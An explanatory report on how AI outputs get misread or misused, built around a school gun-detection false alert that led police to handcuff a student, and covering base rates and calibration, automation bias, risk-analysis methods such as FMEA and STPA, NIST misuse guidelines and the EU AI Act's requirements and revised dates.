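# Anticipating and limiting the misuse and misinterpretation of AI results

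## What it means to misuse or misread an AI result

Many of the AI systems used in policing, medicine, schools and public administration produce a result, such as a score, a match, a forecast or a passage of text, and a person or another computer system decides how to act on it. The developer is the organisation that builds the system or puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work, such as a police force or school district. The intended use is the purpose, users and conditions for which the developer designed the system.

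A result can do harm even when the software performs about as well as its developer promised. Misinterpreting a result means taking it to mean something it does not. Misusing a result means applying it outside its intended use, knowingly or not. The two often overlap, because people who misread a result tend to apply it where it does not belong. A mitigation is anything that makes misuse less likely or less harmful.

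### The path of one alert

An incident at a Maryland school shows how much information about a result can be lost as people pass it on. Since 2023, Baltimore County's public schools have used Gun Detect, software from the Virginia company Omnilert that searches footage from existing surveillance cameras for objects that look like firearms. Its intended role is limited to alerting a person, who, the company told CNN, receives a picture and a short video of each detection and checks whether the threat is real. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's own monitoring staff first review any alert above a set threshold, and school officials then decide whether to involve the police. In Baltimore County, trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety do this second check, validating or canceling each alert. Principals and other administrators receive the same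 notifications, but only for awareness.

On 20 October 2025 the gun detection software flagged a student outside Kenwood High School. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two district safety officials and a school-safety facilitator from the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* (Griffin, 2025) reports that officers pointed their guns at the student, Taki Allen, who had been eating Doritos after football practice, then handcuffed him,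 searched him and found the bag.

The alert did not include everything the officers needed to know. The software can detect a gun only if it is visible to a camera. Gizmodo's *School’s AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* describes the opposite error from the same company's system, which did not detect the gun that a 17-year-old used to kill another student and himself. District officials attributed this to the cameras' placement. The absence of an alert therefore means only that no gun was visible to a camera, not that there was no gun, and the people who rely on the system have to remember the difference themselves.

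Maryland's inspector general for education found that staff had received thousands of alerts since the district bought the system, and that fewer than 1% of them required the police, The Baltimore Banner reported. This record of errors is probably the most useful thing anyone could know about a new alert, but a picture of a student's hand on a phone screen doesn't show it.

The reviewers' judgement got lost too. Three people had already looked for a gun and concluded that there was none, but their conclusion was sent separately, as a text message, and the principal missed it while watching the video and enlarging the image. The inspector general thought that someone zooming in on a phone could easily miss such a message. By the time the matter reached the patrol officers, a possible object in an image was being treated as a person with a weapon, with no mention of doubt.

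When police showed Allen the picture, he could only disagree. A company spokesperson later attributed the alert to the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general attributed it to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand.

Omnilert conceded a false positive but said the system had responded as designed, and the district said much the same, according to Government Technology. They were right in a narrow sense, because the detector flagged something doubtful and human reviewers rejected it within two minutes. Guns were drawn because the alert was still passed along after the reviewers had rejected it.

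### What a flag is worth

A system with fewer than 1% useful alerts is not necessarily a bad one, for arithmetic reasons.

A detector produces a false positive when it flags a case where the thing sought is absent, and a false negative when it misses a case where it is present. The likelihood that a flag is correct depends on the rates of both errors and on the base rate, the share of all examined cases that are truly positive. Suppose a system examines 10,000 cases, of which 1% are truly positive, and it catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 90 positive cases and 495 negative ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

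| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Truly negative | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flags, 90 are right, or about 15%. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. It equals *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the base rate, *s* is the share of true cases the system catches and *f* is the share of negative cases it wrongly flags.

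The calculation is quicker in odds. The software flags 90% of positive cases and 5% of negative ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a case is positive by 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, which is the same 15%. With the same software, a flag would be right two times in three if one case in ten were positive, but less than 2% of the time if one in a thousand were.

"It catches 90%" means that the system flags 90% of true cases, but it is easily misread as meaning that 90% of flags are correct. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because the system in the example is right in about 95% of cases, while a system that never flagged anything would be right in 99%.

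A flag that is right only 15% of the time can still be useful, because a flagged case is about fifteen times more likely to be positive than one picked at random. Whether that is good enough depends on what people do with the flag. It is enough to justify having somebody look at a photograph, but clearly not enough to justify an armed response.

Far fewer than one in a hundred of the things a school camera sees are guns. WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023) reported that three guns had been found in county schools so far as the rollout began. Even good software will send mostly false alerts when it watches thousands of cameras for something that rare. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* explains that designers often deliberately increase the proportion of false alerts by setting a low alert threshold, because they assume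 a miss is worse than a false alarm.

People can also misread the number attached to an alert by taking a score for a probability. A score ranks cases by how strongly they resemble what the system looks for, while a probability is a claim about how often something turns out to be true. Anyone with enough records can check that claim. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies at every level, so that, for example, about 90% of the cases it marks 90% prove positive. A score is not necessarily calibrated just because it falls between 0 and 1.

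Calibration also depends on both the system and the population it is used on. Suppose a developer tunes the example system where one case in ten is positive, and it correctly displays "67%" beside each flag. If the system is then used where one case in a hundred is positive, the same display overstates the chance that a flagged case is positive more than fourfold. Calibration is also not enough to make a system useful. A system that assigned 1% to all of the 10,000 cases would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell which cases are positive.

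Four students sued Omnilert, the school system and the police in November 2026. *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), the announcement from their lawyers, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, alleges that the Kenwood alert gave a 90% probability of a gun. If that was a calibrated probability, nine in ten such alerts should have involved a real gun. The inspector general's figure of under 1% covers alerts of every strength, so both could be true, but only if no more than about one alert in ninety carried a number that high. It seems more likely that the 90% was a score measuring resemblance to a gun, and that its readers had no way to tell.

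### Trusting too much and too little

The terms for these failures predate today's AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, writing about automation such as aircraft landing systems, divided how people deal with it into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is when designers automate functions and managers introduce them without due regard for the effects on human performance, which can lead to both misuse and disuse.

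Researchers still use the scheme. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) restates it but defines abuse as imposing automation without regard to the people affected, a wider group than the operators Parasuraman and Riley had in mind. The meaning of "misuse" has also widened. In AI governance it now usually covers any use outside the intended purpose, so "over-reliance" is the clearer name for what the 1997 paper meant.

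One well-studied cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence or without looking for any. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the standard definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". People commit an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a guard stops watching the door because the gun detector is silent.

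Clinicians are prone to both. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the effect is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, and people are least likely to catch a mistake when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when their shift is nearly over. The paper also notes that a model may keep giving confident wrong answers on cases unlike its training data, so the reader gets no warning to question them.

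The over-reliant reader can also be an AI model. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies these concepts to language models that audit software for security flaws, and examines whether a model relies too heavily on a conventional code-checking tool when the tool reports that code is safe.

Automation bias only partly explains the Kenwood incident. The principal did look for other evidence, watching the video and trying to reach the safety staff, but the crucial piece, the cancellation, was in a text message. Telling people to be more sceptical would not obviously have helped.

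Ignoring a good result is also harmful. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms, which they attributed to designers who did not consider the base rate when trading false alarms against misses. People who have seen hundreds of false alerts stop checking carefully and may miss a real threat, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance across human–AI systems, though the balance varied considerably with context. A warning label that makes users distrust every output equally may therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. A fair test of a mitigation has to count both the correct results people rejected and the wrong ones they accepted.

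### Four kinds of misuse, and the question of intent

Over-reliance describes a reader's attitude to a result but not what the reader does with it. Readers go wrong in four main ways when they use a result.

- Someone misreads the number. A lecturer sees "90%" beside an essay and takes it for a nine-in-ten chance that the student cheated.
- Someone uses the result for another decision. A score meant to help staff screen calls to a child-abuse hotline turns up in a custody dispute. This spread from one decision to others goes by the name of repurposing, or function creep.
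- An estimate becomes a target. A forecast that a patient will need 17 days of nursing care becomes the day on which payment stops.
- Someone knowingly uses the result as cover. A manager who has already decided to dismiss an employee cites a low productivity score as the reason.

Only the use of a result as cover for a decision requires intent, and intent is hard to establish from outside. People may accept advice that fits what they already believed and ignore the rest, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* examines as selective adherence. Whether a manager does this unknowingly or as a pretext, the records show the same score and a decision that agrees with it.

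Organisations blur the line further. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats over-reliance as typically unintentional, but one cause it names is organisations treating AI systems as authoritative, which signals that nobody needs to check them. A director who allowed reviewers two minutes per case, for instance, would not be telling them to rubber-stamp the results, but should expect them to. This is close to what Parasuraman and Riley call "abuse", which does not require anyone to mean harm.

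The wording of the Kenwood lawsuit has the same ambiguity. The students' lawyers accuse Omnilert's staff, the principal and the police of "missing or ignoring" clear evidence that there was no gun. Missing evidence is different from ignoring it, and a timeline cannot show which happened. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities had the boys been white. The inspector general found that the software showed no bias, but the grandfather's question was about the person who passed the alert on.

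Whether someone misuses a result through carelessness or in bad faith matters a great deal for assigning blame, but less for preventing misuse. A cancellation that reaches everyone who received the alert stops people who would have misused the alert carelessly, and the others can't claim they didn't know.

### Kinds of mitigation

Developers and deployers can change what people see, for instance by showing a range or a track record instead of a bare percentage. At Kenwood, the inspector general recommended that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone would see alerts in the same format. Developers and deployers can also restrict who sees a result. Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, ten of them from the police department, and the inspector general asked the district to review how many people get alerts.

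A deployer can require independent evidence for a result before anyone acts on it. A human check does not always provide that evidence. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a survey of how large companies respond to AI risks, quotes a warning from the software company Palantir that people supervising self-driving vehicles can make an emergency worse, because long inactivity leaves them unready to step in.

Users learn from documentation and training what a result means and where it stops being valid. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) asks agencies to record what an AI system is for, what it is not for, how they designed it and what its limitations are, and to make that record accessible to every potential consumer of the output. Training is harder to verify afterward. Investigators heard that Baltimore County's administrators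 were trained in person before the system went live, but the inspector general could not confirm this without attendance logs.

Monitoring and appeal catch problems that the other measures miss. Someone periodically checks whether the results still hold up, and the people affected can contest them. The intelligence framework also includes the question of whether the person who receives a complaint has the authority to modify, limit or stop the system.

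The last resort is to stop using the system, either permanently or until certain conditions are met. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page, the Kenwood students have asked the court to bar the county and its schools from using Gun Detect, or anything comparable, until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

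## How developers analyse misuse before release, and what the law asks of them

Most mitigations take less effort when a developer plans them before release, but planning them requires guessing how people will misread or misuse a result nobody has seen yet. Engineers have several methods for this, many of them older than today's AI. An invented system makes these methods easier to compare.

Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment. Every evening, the model scores each of the next day's patients from 0 to 100. The company intends clerks to phone high-scoring patients to remind them and offer help with transport. If nobody phones, about 60% of patients who score above 70 miss their appointment.

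A clerk could also use the score to double-book, giving the slot to a second patient in the hope that the first won't come. A manager could use it to drop patients by cancelling their appointments or refusing them new ones. The company built the model for neither purpose, but staff at a busy hospital will probably think of both fairly soon.

### Going through the tasks one by one

American military engineers introduced failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, in the late 1940s. A team lists the parts of a product or the steps of a process and works out how each could fail, why, and what would follow. It then gives each failure three marks, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise, and detection is how likely the existing checks are to miss the problem. The team multiplies the three marks to get a risk priority number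 and addresses the failures with the highest numbers first. Here is one row for the hospital model, with invented marks.

| Step | Failure | Cause | Effect | Existing check | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk reads the score while filling tomorrow's clinic | Clerk takes "80" to mean the patient won't come, and gives the slot away | Screen shows a bare number | Patient arrives, nobody can see them, and a wound check is late | A note in the manual | 7 | 5 | 8 | 280 |

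The company might replace the number with a sentence such as "about 6 in 10 patients like this one miss their appointment" and then mark the row again.

Multiplying the marks looks more exact than it is, because they are only rankings and an 8 is not twice as bad as a 4. It can also rank a serious failure below a minor one. A fatal failure with marks of 10, 2 and 2 scores 40, while a nuisance with marks of 3, 5 and 4 scores 60. In 2019 the joint handbook of the American and German car industries replaced the multiplication with a lookup table that gives severity the most weight.

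Makers of medical devices follow a broader process under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing their risks. The manufacturer writes down the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, then traces the sequence of events through which a hazard could hurt someone. Under the standard, manufacturers should design the danger out if they can, add protective features if they can't, and rely on warnings and training last. For the hospital model, that would mean taking the score off the booking screen before adding another warning to the manual.

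A related standard, IEC 62366-1, deals with how people use a device, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on the same subject in 2016. Both involve a use-related risk analysis, in which analysts consider what a user has to notice, understand and do in each task. The result looks much like the table above, except that the FDA advises companies to judge risks by severity, because nobody can estimate with much confidence how often people will make a given mistake. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm. Companies then watch people attempt the critical tasks in realistic conditions, with at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, and some mistakes come to light only during these tests.

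These rules would probably not cover the no-show model in the United States, where the legal definition of a medical device excludes software for administrative work such as scheduling appointments. Its developer should still use the method, because a clerk who misreads a score can delay a cancer check-up, just as a faulty scanner can.

Analyses of this kind catch clerks' mistakes well but often miss deliberate misuse by managers. Each row starts from a task the developer has already listed, and no manual lists "drop the patients most likely to miss appointments" as a task. IEC 62366-1 classes deliberate violations that a manufacturer could not reasonably prevent through interface design as "abnormal use" and excludes them from the usability process. FMEA also considers failures one at a time, so it can miss problems in how one step leads to the next. At Kenwood High School, the reviewers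 rejected the false alert within two minutes, but the problem was in how their cancellation was passed on.

### Following the instructions and the feedback

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents in which the parts may all work as designed but their interactions cause harm.

The analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, showing the instructions that go down and the information that comes back up. For every instruction, or control action, they look for four ways it could be unsafe:

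- nobody gives it when it is necessary;
- somebody gives it when they shouldn't;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

Finally they work out why a sensible person might do any of these things.

In the hospital, managers set targets for clerks, clerks control the bookings, and attendance records go back to the managers and to the company. One unsafe control action would read: *the clerk cancels an appointment because of a high score, when the patient still needs the visit and would have come.*

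This could happen in several ways. The clerk may wrongly assume that the score takes medical need into account. The manager's target may count missed appointments but not cancelled ones, so that cancelling improves the figures. Mistakes would also go uncorrected, because a patient without an appointment can't turn up and prove the score wrong. The hospital would see fewer missed appointments, the company would hear that its product was a success, and neither would have a record of the patients who would have come.

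An FMEA team might never have noticed the missing feedback, because no single step failed. Once analysts have found it, the remedy is fairly simple. The hospital bars clerks from cancelling on a score alone and reports its cancellations by score.

STPA takes time, though, and it depends on knowing how the hospital really runs. A developer with two hundred customers has to guess at each one's targets and workarounds. The method also lists many unsafe actions but has no built-in way to estimate which are likely, so the team has to decide by other means which to deal with first.

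### Workshops

Workshop methods are looser and quicker. Consequence scanning, which the British think tank Doteveryone published in 2019, is a meeting that a product team can repeat whenever it plans a new feature. The team lists the intended and unintended consequences, picks out those it wants to encourage or reduce, and sorts them by whether it can act on them, influence them or only monitor them. For the no-show model, one person might write "clerks spend the afternoon on the phone" and another "people without a car always get the shared slots".

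Microsoft's harms modelling gives participants more guidance. They work through a list of kinds of harm, including injury, denial of consequential services and infringement of human rights, and judge each by its severity, scale, probability and frequency. Participants who read "denial of consequential services" would probably think of patients being dropped within minutes. An hour with a good list may therefore be more useful than a week of FMEA for identifying this kind of harm.

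The harms a workshop identifies depend heavily on who takes part. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) point out in *ECHO* that experts can narrow the range of harms a team considers, and that lay people may think of everyday consequences the experts overlook. Their method, also called ECHO, begins with vignettes, short made-up stories that each place one kind of bias in a particular setting. One such bias is deployment bias, which arises when people use a model in a context it was not designed for, often by letting a tool that was meant to assist make the decision itself. Participants and a language model then mark which harms seem plausible, and the researchers arrange the answers in a grid with the biases on one axis and the people affected on the other.

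Tantalaki and colleagues have applied this to hiring and to diagnosing disease. A vignette for the hospital might describe a patient whose bus failed to come twice last winter and whose appointments are now all double-booked. The grid would record what people consider plausible, which helps in listing possible problems but not in estimating how often they will happen.

### Tools that generate or retrieve harms

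Software can help developers anticipate misuse. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes several earlier tools before introducing its own. With AHA!, a developer describes how an organisation will use a system, and a language model writes examples of harm for each group of people involved. According to *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), AHA! also uses crowd workers. ExploreGen starts a step earlier, by generating possible uses of a technology and sorting them by the risk categories of the EU AI Act. For the no-show model, it might produce "reminder calls", "overbooking clinics" and "deciding who keeps a place on the waiting list".

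Farsight is a tool for people who build applications by prompting a language model. It converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves reports of past AI incidents with similar embeddings. It also generates possible uses, affected groups and harms, which the developer can edit.

Rao and colleagues object that most of these tools rely solely on language models, which invent things and often lack knowledge of the particular field. They also object that AHA! and Farsight identify the risks of a use without considering which model is used. In their example, a developer would get the same warnings for an image generator trained on pornographic pictures as for one trained on safe pictures. Two models that predict no-shows could differ in a similar way if one had learned from records in which clerks logged late arrivals as absences.

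RiskRAG, their alternative, draws on existing model cards and reports of AI incidents. Model cards are documents, often published with a model, that describe its uses and limits. Of the 450,000 cards the researchers collected from the website Hugging Face, only 14% discussed risks, and 96% of those had copied the discussion from a pool of 2,672 cards. The researchers combined the 2,672 distinct risk sections with 649 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. RiskRAG searches this material for entries relevant to a given model and passes them to a language model, which writes a report listing sample uses, the risks of each and possible mitigations.

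Retrieval keeps the report closer to real evidence, but the report also misses what that evidence leaves out. Studies that Rao and colleagues cite found that the risk sections of model cards deal mostly with technical limitations. A developer is more likely to write that a model performs poorly on children's records than that a manager might use it to get rid of patients.

RiskLens focuses on choosing the right incidents. Tang and colleagues gathered 2,034 incidents and 10,443 AI products, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe each by the same eight features, including the type of technology, field of application, target users and form of output. When a developer enters a new product, the program compares it with each incident and shows the five that score highest.

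The score works as follows. Each feature has a weight, and the program adds that weight to a running total whenever the product and the incident have the same value for it. It then measures how similar the two written descriptions are, multiplies the similarity by another weight, and adds the result and a fixed constant. Finally it converts the total into a number between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve. If three features matched with weights of 0.6 each, the text similarity was 0.5 with a weight of 2, and the constant was −2, the total would be 0.8 and the score about 0.69. (These weights are invented.)

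To find the real weights, the researchers sampled 50,000 pairs of products and incidents from the first part of their collection. GPT-4o marked each pair from 1 to 5 on six points, including contextual relevance and exploitability. The researchers averaged the marks and rescaled them from 0 to 1. They then adjusted the weights on 40,000 of the pairs so that the formula matched GPT-4o's marks as closely as possible, and kept the other 10,000 for checking. The score therefore predicts how relevant GPT-4o would consider an incident, although a number like 0.69 is easily misread as the probability that the incident will happen again.

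Because a feature either matches or doesn't, when the product is for hospitals, an incident in which a welfare office used a score to cut off people's benefits would get no credit for its field of application, even though it may be the most instructive case in the collection. It could still rank high if its text or other features were similar. After a study with 21 participants, the researchers added 13 more features, including the vulnerable groups affected and the existing safeguards, which should help with cases like this.

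Any tool that relies on past incidents can retrieve only those that somebody noticed and reported. Journalists cover a gun detector that leads to a teenager being handcuffed, but they probably don't cover a patient's follow-up appointment disappearing from the schedule.

### Comparing the model with the job

In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) compare the performance a model can realistically reach with the performance the task requires. They call a shortfall a mismatch, and they want teams to look for mismatches before writing any code. They define performance broadly, as how well the model does something that a person needs, so high accuracy on a test set does not rule out a mismatch.

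The researchers built on an existing grid with three levels of expertise a task requires and three levels of performance needed for users to find it valuable. Voicemail transcription software can be useful even if it makes a fair number of mistakes, but court transcription software can't. They reviewed 774 examples of AI (261 cases of harm, 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies) and noted what had contributed to each mismatch, such as poor data. They turned these factors into seven matrices on which a team can place an idea to see whether it falls in a risky area.

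The hospital model shows why the comparison has to be made for each use. Of 100 patients who score above 70, about 40 would have come anyway, and the effect on them depends on how the hospital uses the score.

| Use of the score | What happens to the 40 who would have come | Performance required |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder call | They answer a call they didn't need | Moderate |
| Double-booking | They may have to share a slot, and somebody waits | High |
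| Dropping the patient | They lose care they would have attended | Close to perfect, if the hospital should do it at all |

Near-perfect predictions of missed appointments are not realistic, because people miss them for reasons like a sick child or a car that won't start, which no booking record can show the evening before. The model is therefore suitable for deciding whom to call with a reminder but far too inaccurate for deciding whom to drop, and the company can work this out before training anything.

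The method has a large gap for anticipating misuse, because Saxena and colleagues left out deliberate misuse and concentrated on systems that did harm while people used them as intended. A team that placed only the reminder calls on the matrices would find nothing wrong. It would have to identify the other two uses another way, perhaps in a workshop.

### When somebody means to do harm

Security engineers plan for deliberate harm by threat modelling. They list what is worth attacking, who would want to attack it, what those people can already do and which routes are open to them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted this method to large AI models in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a set of voluntary guidelines also known as AI 800-1. NIST released the second public draft in January 2025, partly to carry out an executive order on AI that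 President Trump revoked the same month.

The NIST draft covers models that could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Before training such a model, the developer studies similar models already in use, which NIST calls proxy models, to forecast what the new one will be able to do. The developer then writes a threat profile for each danger, which identifies who might misuse the model, the sequence of tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model would help with and the harm that would result.

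For each profile, the developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, counting only the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Later, the developer measures the model's abilities and hires a red team to act as attackers and try to get past the safeguards. The guidelines recommend giving the red team at least as much information as a real attacker would have, and making its job easier if it has less time or expertise than an attacker would.

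A no-show model is far outside the scope of these guidelines, but the threat profile format fits it surprisingly well. The actor is a manager under pressure to reduce missed appointments. The tasks are exporting the scores, sorting them and removing the highest-scoring patients from the list. The model helps only with the sorting, which the manager could already do using a count of past absences, so by this measure the marginal risk is small. But a commercial product has an authority that a count of absences lacks, and it lets the manager say that the system made the decision. A threat profile that lists only capabilities would miss this, so the company should add it separately.

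Once a team has listed the threats, it still has to judge whether any of them is likely. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) divide the evidence for this into plausibility, performance and observed use.

Plausibility is whether the system can do the harmful thing at all, even once. Red teams usually test it. A success is convincing, but a failure proves little, because a better prompt or an extra tool might have succeeded. Testers who are employees know the system best but may feel pressure to play down risks before a launch, while outside contractors may have to sign agreements that keep them from speaking publicly.

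Performance is how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the harmful task compared with the alternatives. In one exercise that Goldstein and Sastry describe, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The result attracted policymakers' attention, but the exercise did not compare the chatbots with a search engine, and later studies that did had less clear results. Field experiments can come closer to real conditions, though nobody could ethically run one with a bioweapon. Kreps and Kriner sent letters, some written by people and some by AI, to 7,132 state legislators in the United States, and found that the legislators answered the AI-written letters only a few percent less often.

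Observed use is whether people actually misuse a system in a given way, and it often differs from what analysts expected. In the 1980s American officials worried that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police. Developers can look for misuse in their own logs, journalists' investigations and incident databases, though people who misuse a system usually try to conceal it.

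For the hospital, plausibility is quick to establish, because anyone who can export a list can sort it. To test performance, the company would check whether the scores identify absentees better than a simple count of past absences does. To assess observed use, it would compare cancellations among patients with high and low scores a few months after launch, so it has to make sure before launch that the hospital will keep those records. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that their framework needs a list of threats to start from, and that the possible list is almost endless for general-purpose systems.

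### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems ("providers" in the Act) to do this sort of analysis. The duty depends partly on a system's intended purpose, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines as the use the provider specifies, including the context and conditions. The provider's advertising and sales material count as well as its instructions. If the hospital company's brochure promised to "fill every empty slot", the company would have trouble arguing later that it never intended double-booking.

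Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The definition makes no exception for deliberate acts, so it can cover the manager who misuses the scores on purpose as well as the clerk who does so carelessly. The part about other systems would apply if the hospital's booking software read the scores and released the slots automatically.

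Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider has to:

- identify the known and foreseeable risks of using the system as intended;
- estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate other risks that come to light from monitoring after the system is on the market;
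- adopt measures against the risks it identified.

The article requires the provider to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but the duty to adopt measures refers back to the risks of intended use. A literal reading would let the company evaluate the danger that managers will drop patients and then do nothing about it. A later paragraph of the same article, on choosing measures, refers more broadly to the risks the provider has identified and evaluated, so a court might well take a stricter view. That paragraph also puts the remedies in much the same order as ISO 14971, with better design first and information and training last.

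Article 13 addresses misinterpretation by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and any foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

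Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Springlex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024). A hospital would be unlikely to meet that standard if it assigned oversight to a clerk who isn't allowed to overrule the manager.

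All of this applies only if the system is high-risk, and the hospital model shows how hard that can be to determine. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential services, including healthcare. Software for reminder calls is probably not on the list, but software that a public hospital uses to decide who may keep an appointment could be. Annex III has exemptions for minor and preparatory tasks, but according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, they don't cover systems that profile people. A system that scores each patient probably does that.

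Under Article 25, a hospital that changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider then has to give the hospital technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give it the access it needs for testing. An amendment the European Union adopted on 8 July 2026 sets out these obligations in more detail, but still exempts a provider that has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A warning in the manual against dropping patients may therefore also release the provider from its duty to help a hospital that ignores the warning.

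### The new dates

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them, because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. These are the dates in the official text:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain generators of intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
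| Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. But if the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. A public hospital that started using a high-risk model to predict missed appointments in 2027 could therefore run it for about three years before Articles 9 to 14 applied.

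The amendment doesn't change the wording of Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26, but it allows the European Commission to limit some of the requirements for AI in regulated products where other EU law already gives equivalent protection. It also softens the rule on AI literacy, which applies to ordinary systems as well. Providers and deployers now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, so the rule offers little protection against a clerk mistaking a score of 80 for a certainty.

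### What counts as foreseeable

The developer of the no-show model can state its purpose in one sentence, so a use outside that purpose is easy to recognise. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this, because people use the model to write letters, check code and ask about their symptoms. The Act has separate rules for such models, and Article 9 applies only when somebody builds one into a high-risk system. Even then, it is unclear how much misuse the provider should have foreseen.

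There is a case for expecting developers to foresee little misuse. NIST acknowledges that misuse is hard to anticipate because people can apply these models in fields the developer never considered, and that nobody can reliably predict which dangerous abilities a model will have. Harm also depends on things the developer doesn't see, such as a user's motives and resources or the targets in a particular hospital. If every conceivable misuse counted as foreseeable, the word would exclude nothing, and providers would spend their effort on endless lists.

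The argument for expecting more of developers is that they can learn from experience. Once people have misused one chatbot in a certain way, the developer of the next can hardly claim that the same misuse was unforeseeable. Studying proxy models and using tools to retrieve past incidents both rely on the idea that misuse of one system helps predict misuse of another. In *Risk, Reasonableness, and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann interprets the Act as requiring providers to anticipate foreseeable misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art. Under that interpretation, the duty would grow as the methods improve.

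The two positions are closer than they seem, because they concern different levels of detail. A developer can foresee that people will mistake fluent medical text for a diagnosis, but not which clinic will put it in a patient's file. It seems reasonable to hold the model's developer responsible for the general pattern and the organisation that adapts or uses the model responsible for the particular case. NIST divides the work roughly this way, with the original developer passing on what it knows and those downstream managing the risks of their own setting.

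The European Union has now written a more definite test for one kind of misuse. From 2 December 2026, nobody may market a system in the EU whose purpose is to generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems made for other purposes if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light. Deployers break the rule only if they use a system in order to make such material.

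The word "reproducible" matters because testers can check for it. The general definition of foreseeable misuse requires a judgement about how people will behave, but here the legislators have already named the harm, so an investigator can try ordinary prompts and well-known tricks and see whether the forbidden image appears again. However, the regulation doesn't set a success rate at which an output counts as reproducible, and a system that fails once in ten thousand attempts will fail every day if enough people use it.

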